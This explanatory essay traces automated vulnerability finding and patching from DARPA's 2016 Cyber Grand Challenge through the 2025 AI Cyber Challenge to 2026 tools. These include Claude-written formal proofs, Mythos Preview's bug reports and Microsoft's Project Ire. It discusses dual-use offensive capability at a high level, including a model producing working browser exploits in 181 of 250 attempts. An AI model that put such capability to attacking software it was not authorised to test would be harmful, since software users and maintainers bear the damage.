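Teams that combine people and AI agents are now common. In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). The agents' own accounts earned only 4.6% of all points. Strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools, so these figures do not show that the agents caused their high rankings.

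Hack The Box had run a better comparison in November 2025, when it gave the same 36 problems to human-only teams and to teams of people with AI. AI helped average players much more than the best ones. Teams with AI solved problems at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best teams with AI were three to four times as fast, but they solved at most 32 problems, while one human-only team solved all 36.

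Blue Water, a large alliance of human teams, won the main DEF CON contest in August 2026 with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797. The problems were very different from the uniform programs of the CGC. Teams had to write code in an invented language of bird emoji, work with an unfamiliar computer architecture and protect a 1994 web browser. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, mentions no autonomous entrant and does not discuss how much the players used AI. In a separate car-hacking contest at the same conference, the winning team combined AI with human judgment, according to its employer, AUTOCRYPT (2026). It solved every problem in 25 of the 50 hours allowed.

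Some organisers of hacking contests have banned AI. LakeCTF banned it from a recent final, according to EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts the contest. Chess tournaments banned computer help because any player with a phone could cheat by consulting a program stronger than the world champion. Hacking contests have reason to ban AI well before it is better than the best players, since it already makes most players much faster.

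### Has there been a Deep Blue result?

In 2015, one observer at DEF CON told Defense One that a machine would beat a human in seven to ten years, and that the machine would have the advantage if the contest were decided by flags captured within a time limit. By a loose standard, this happened a little late, when Anthropic's agents beat four teams of good students.

Deep Blue met a stricter standard by beating the reigning champion in a full match under the usual rules for human players. The equivalent in hacking would be an autonomous system finishing ahead of a team like Blue Water in a contest designed for people. None of the 2026 contests described here produced that result, though a machine may have won a smaller event.

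The contests may also lag behind the newest models. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute. This shows considerable skill at breaking in, but the models weren't competing against human teams, so the result doesn't show how they would rank among them.

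## What Walker said the machines of 2016 could do and what they needed next

On the day of the final, in DARPA's announcement of Mayhem's win, Walker said the CGC had given "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine speed and at scale was possible. The results support the claim about speed well, since the machines patched copies of famous bugs in minutes. They support the claim about scale less well, because seven supercomputers together proved flaws in only 20 of 82 small programs.

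The next day, Walker listed the prototypes' limits, according to the Department of Defense. They ran only on a very simple research operating system and used a huge amount of computing power on small example programs. The bugs they found were impressive but less complex than those in real software. Such machines still needed a huge amount of engineering before they could guard a working network. In July, Walker had also declined to guess when machines would beat people at breaking into networks.

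Attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. When DARPA confirmed the winners, Walker said automation "may someday" overcome that advantage and give the defence "a chance at a fair fight".

The winners of DARPA's next contest of this kind judged the CGC similarly in *ATLANTIS* (2025), calling it a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture".

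### Real software at a usable cost

DARPA returned to the problem in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for cyber reasoning systems that use large language models. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, including Shellphish and Trail of Bits, which had both entered the CGC. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the contest based on its records and the finalists' code, call it a "spiritual successor" to the CGC. But the two finals tested different things:

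| | CGC final, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 82 small programs written for DECREE | 24 open-source projects in C and Java |
| What the machines received | Compiled programs | Source code |
| Running time | Just over 9 hours | About 143 hours |
| Resources per team | A supercomputer with about 1,000 cores | Up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model use |
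| Proof of a flaw | Specific control over the program | A crash or other abnormal behaviour |
| Rival machines | Attacked one another | Did not attack one another |

The organisers planted 63 flaws in software totalling about 54 million lines of code. The seven systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

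DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office behind the contest, gave the same figure per "successful task" in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode. Either way, the figure covers running the systems and excludes the two years the teams spent building them.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched.

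Much of this was possible without language models. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws in a laboratory, for up to six hours per test program, and found 34 of the 63. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs more often have to follow elaborate rules.

The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, and the researchers credit language models with most of that gain. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system knew which lines of code had just changed, so a model could read the change and work out an input that would trigger the flaw. Models could also learn a file format from the source code and write a short program to generate valid files. They could design inputs that would still work after the program had decoded or decompressed them.

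In 2016, the machines relied largely on symbolic execution to get past such obstacles. Only one finalist, Team Atlanta, still used a form of it in 2025. Fisher said the competitors had started out sceptical of language models and had expected traditional program analysis to win. The models still had clear weaknesses, such as small errors that added up over long sequences of encryption steps.

Language models also wrote the patches, but many of these were wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two simpler patching agents and had experts check the results. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, although all of them had passed every automatic test. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. The two top-scoring contest systems did better, but about 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong, which is too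 many for a machine that installs its own patches without human approval.

Walker's warning about engineering also proved correct. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to how reliably the systems ran. One project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crippled two of Atlanta's rivals. The researchers estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have reached the top three if it had run reliably.

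The contest therefore removed the first limit Walker named, the research operating system, and greatly eased the next two. It did not show that a machine could defend a live network, and it tested less of that task than the CGC had because no rivals attacked.

All seven finalists released their systems as open-source software. Zhang and colleagues warn that most small projects could not easily run them because the teams had designed them for large cloud budgets. Trail of Bits has also released a version for laptops.

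Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, joined Microsoft with several teammates and built a scanner that checks many of the company's products before release. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim said that older program analysis is still much faster and cheaper than a language model for some jobs, such as mapping which parts of a program call others. He also said that models remain poor at finding logic errors where a program departs from a formal specification. Hackers had complained in 2015 that the CGC left out logic errors, which were still hard to find more than a decade later.

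### Proving that flaws are absent

A fuzzer that finds nothing may have missed a flaw. Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee by proving mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw, whatever input it receives. In his closing speech in 2016, Walker told the audience about a DARPA-funded, formally verified control system for a small drone. He asked the hackers to find out how secure it really was, and hoped DARPA would later call for "new frontiers" in the field.

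The main obstacle was the cost of expert labour. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would remove it because their mistakes do little harm in this kind of work. A small, trustworthy program rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, showed this working on a large scale. They used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs ran to 180 million lines.

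The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software and also supplied the software for the AI Cyber Challenge. Each library comes with small test programs that feed it inputs. A fuzzer runs each test on as many inputs as time allows, whereas Claude proved that the test would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input below 64 MB. The proofs covered 239 of these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

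The guarantee that the 123 libraries are secure covers only the parts of each library that the tests use, and only when they run on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most computers use other processors, including the widely used x86 family. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Its makers believe it is the first such proof to be published.

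Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the more general point that a proof verifies only its own model of the program and its own specification, the statement of what the program should do. It is easy to specify that a program never crashes, but much harder to specify that it never shows a patient's record to the wrong person, and a program can satisfy the first specification while violating the second.

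Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* presents proofs that take little effort to produce as a possible way out of the race to patch each new flaw. This now looks realistic for crashes and memory errors, which made up most of the CGC's flaws. But if the software had to be repaired to complete the proof, users benefit only once they install the repaired version.

### Patches in minutes and a label on the box

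In 2016, Walker asked his audience to imagine a text message from the system that guards their business, saying it had just learned of a flaw in their document reader and written a patch by itself. If a patch failed, the machine would have to fix that too, according to CyberScoop.

Machines can now write many patches in under an hour, but installing them often takes months. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said at the 2025 final that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. Hospitals rely on old, specialised equipment that they can't easily switch off. In 2016, vendors typically took roughly 24 days to issue a patch. Even if the 491 days include those 24, cutting them to 45 minutes would shorten a hospital's wait by only about 5%.

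Organisations that control their own code can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic*, a May 2026 CyberScoop report. Anthropic also said businesses had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with its Claude Security product. Neither figure measures how much of the work people still did.

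Walker also wanted products to carry a sticker naming the machine that had investigated their security and the one that would guard it in future. CyberScoop compared the idea to nutrition labels on food. The closest thing today may be a public ledger in which Anthropic (2026) lists flaws Claude has found in open-source software. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters that is computed from the full report but reveals nothing about the flaw. Once the software's maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text is unchanged.

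The ledger names the machine, as Walker wanted, but it lists flaws rather than products. If a program is missing from it, a buyer cannot tell whether Claude examined the program and found nothing or never examined it. The ledger also does not name a machine that will guard the program later.

### Would open release favour defenders?

Walker accepted that attackers could use the same tools as defenders. According to Nextgov, he said in July 2016 that all computer security tools are "dual use" but "become defensive through openness". The evidence from 2026 tests his prediction that defenders would patch the flaws first.

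Defenders can now find flaws in large numbers. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91%, though the ones they reviewed were probably among the stronger candidates.

Patching was far slower. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes, or about one for every 16 reports. This early count probably makes them look slower than they were, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic later found that many of those it had sent by the autumn were duplicates. But Anthropic blamed the backlog on a shortage of people to check reports and to design and deploy patches, and a better tool for finding flaws would make that shortage worse. Fixes also don't protect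 users until they install them.

Attackers may need less time. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on known flaws in a browser component, with some of the browser's protections removed. The model produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice.

Walker's premise therefore holds best for a company like Mozilla, which has the staff to fix its own code, and worst for volunteer projects and hospitals. Anthropic took the opposite approach, giving Mythos Preview to selected partners first. It said in May 2026 that it had not released models of that class to the public because nobody had adequate safeguards against misuse. This gives some defenders a head start, but smaller projects outside the programme must wait for help. Open release would give those projects access immediately, but it would give attackers access too. Until patches reach users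 faster, a period of restricted access seems the safer choice for the strongest tools. Walker's case for openness better suits tools that find flaws no faster than people can fix them.

### Project Ire

The AI Cyber Challenge gave its machines source code, but Walker kept working on compiled programs. At Microsoft he was a research manager on Project Ire, an AI agent, announced in August 2025, that decides whether an unfamiliar file is malware. Ire analyzes the file with reverse-engineering tools, including angr, the framework behind Mechanical Phish. It uses a language model to work out what each important function does and records the evidence for its verdict.

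Malware is in one respect harder to confirm than the CGC's flaws. A referee could test a proof of vulnerability by running it, but no such test exists for malice, because legitimate programs also hide their workings or shut down other software, as Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains in part. Ire therefore checks its report against the recorded evidence and statements from human experts.

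Microsoft gave two main measures of Ire's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that Ire flags.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

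The second test was closer to real work. Its figures imply that a little over half of the files were malicious, and that Ire caught nearly 600 of them and missed more than 1,600. Files it flagged as malicious usually were, but a file it cleared could easily be dangerous. Ire is therefore useful for reducing the experts' workload, but it can't replace them.

Walker told Help Net Security, in its article *Project Ire*, that the agent had sometimes contradicted a human expert and been right. He concluded that people and AI have complementary strengths and stressed the need for a detailed record of the agent's reasoning. He did not say how often the expert had been right in such disagreements.

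Microsoft has published little about Ire's performance since then. It revised its web page *Project Ire* in June 2026, but still reported only the driver results and said that Ire "will ship" as part of its Defender security software. Walker was due to speak at DEF CON in August 2025, on the AI Cyber Challenge's stage. The AIxCC (2025) schedule lists his talk only as "Autonomous System Demo". Microsoft had announced Ire a few days earlier, so he probably planned to show Ire.
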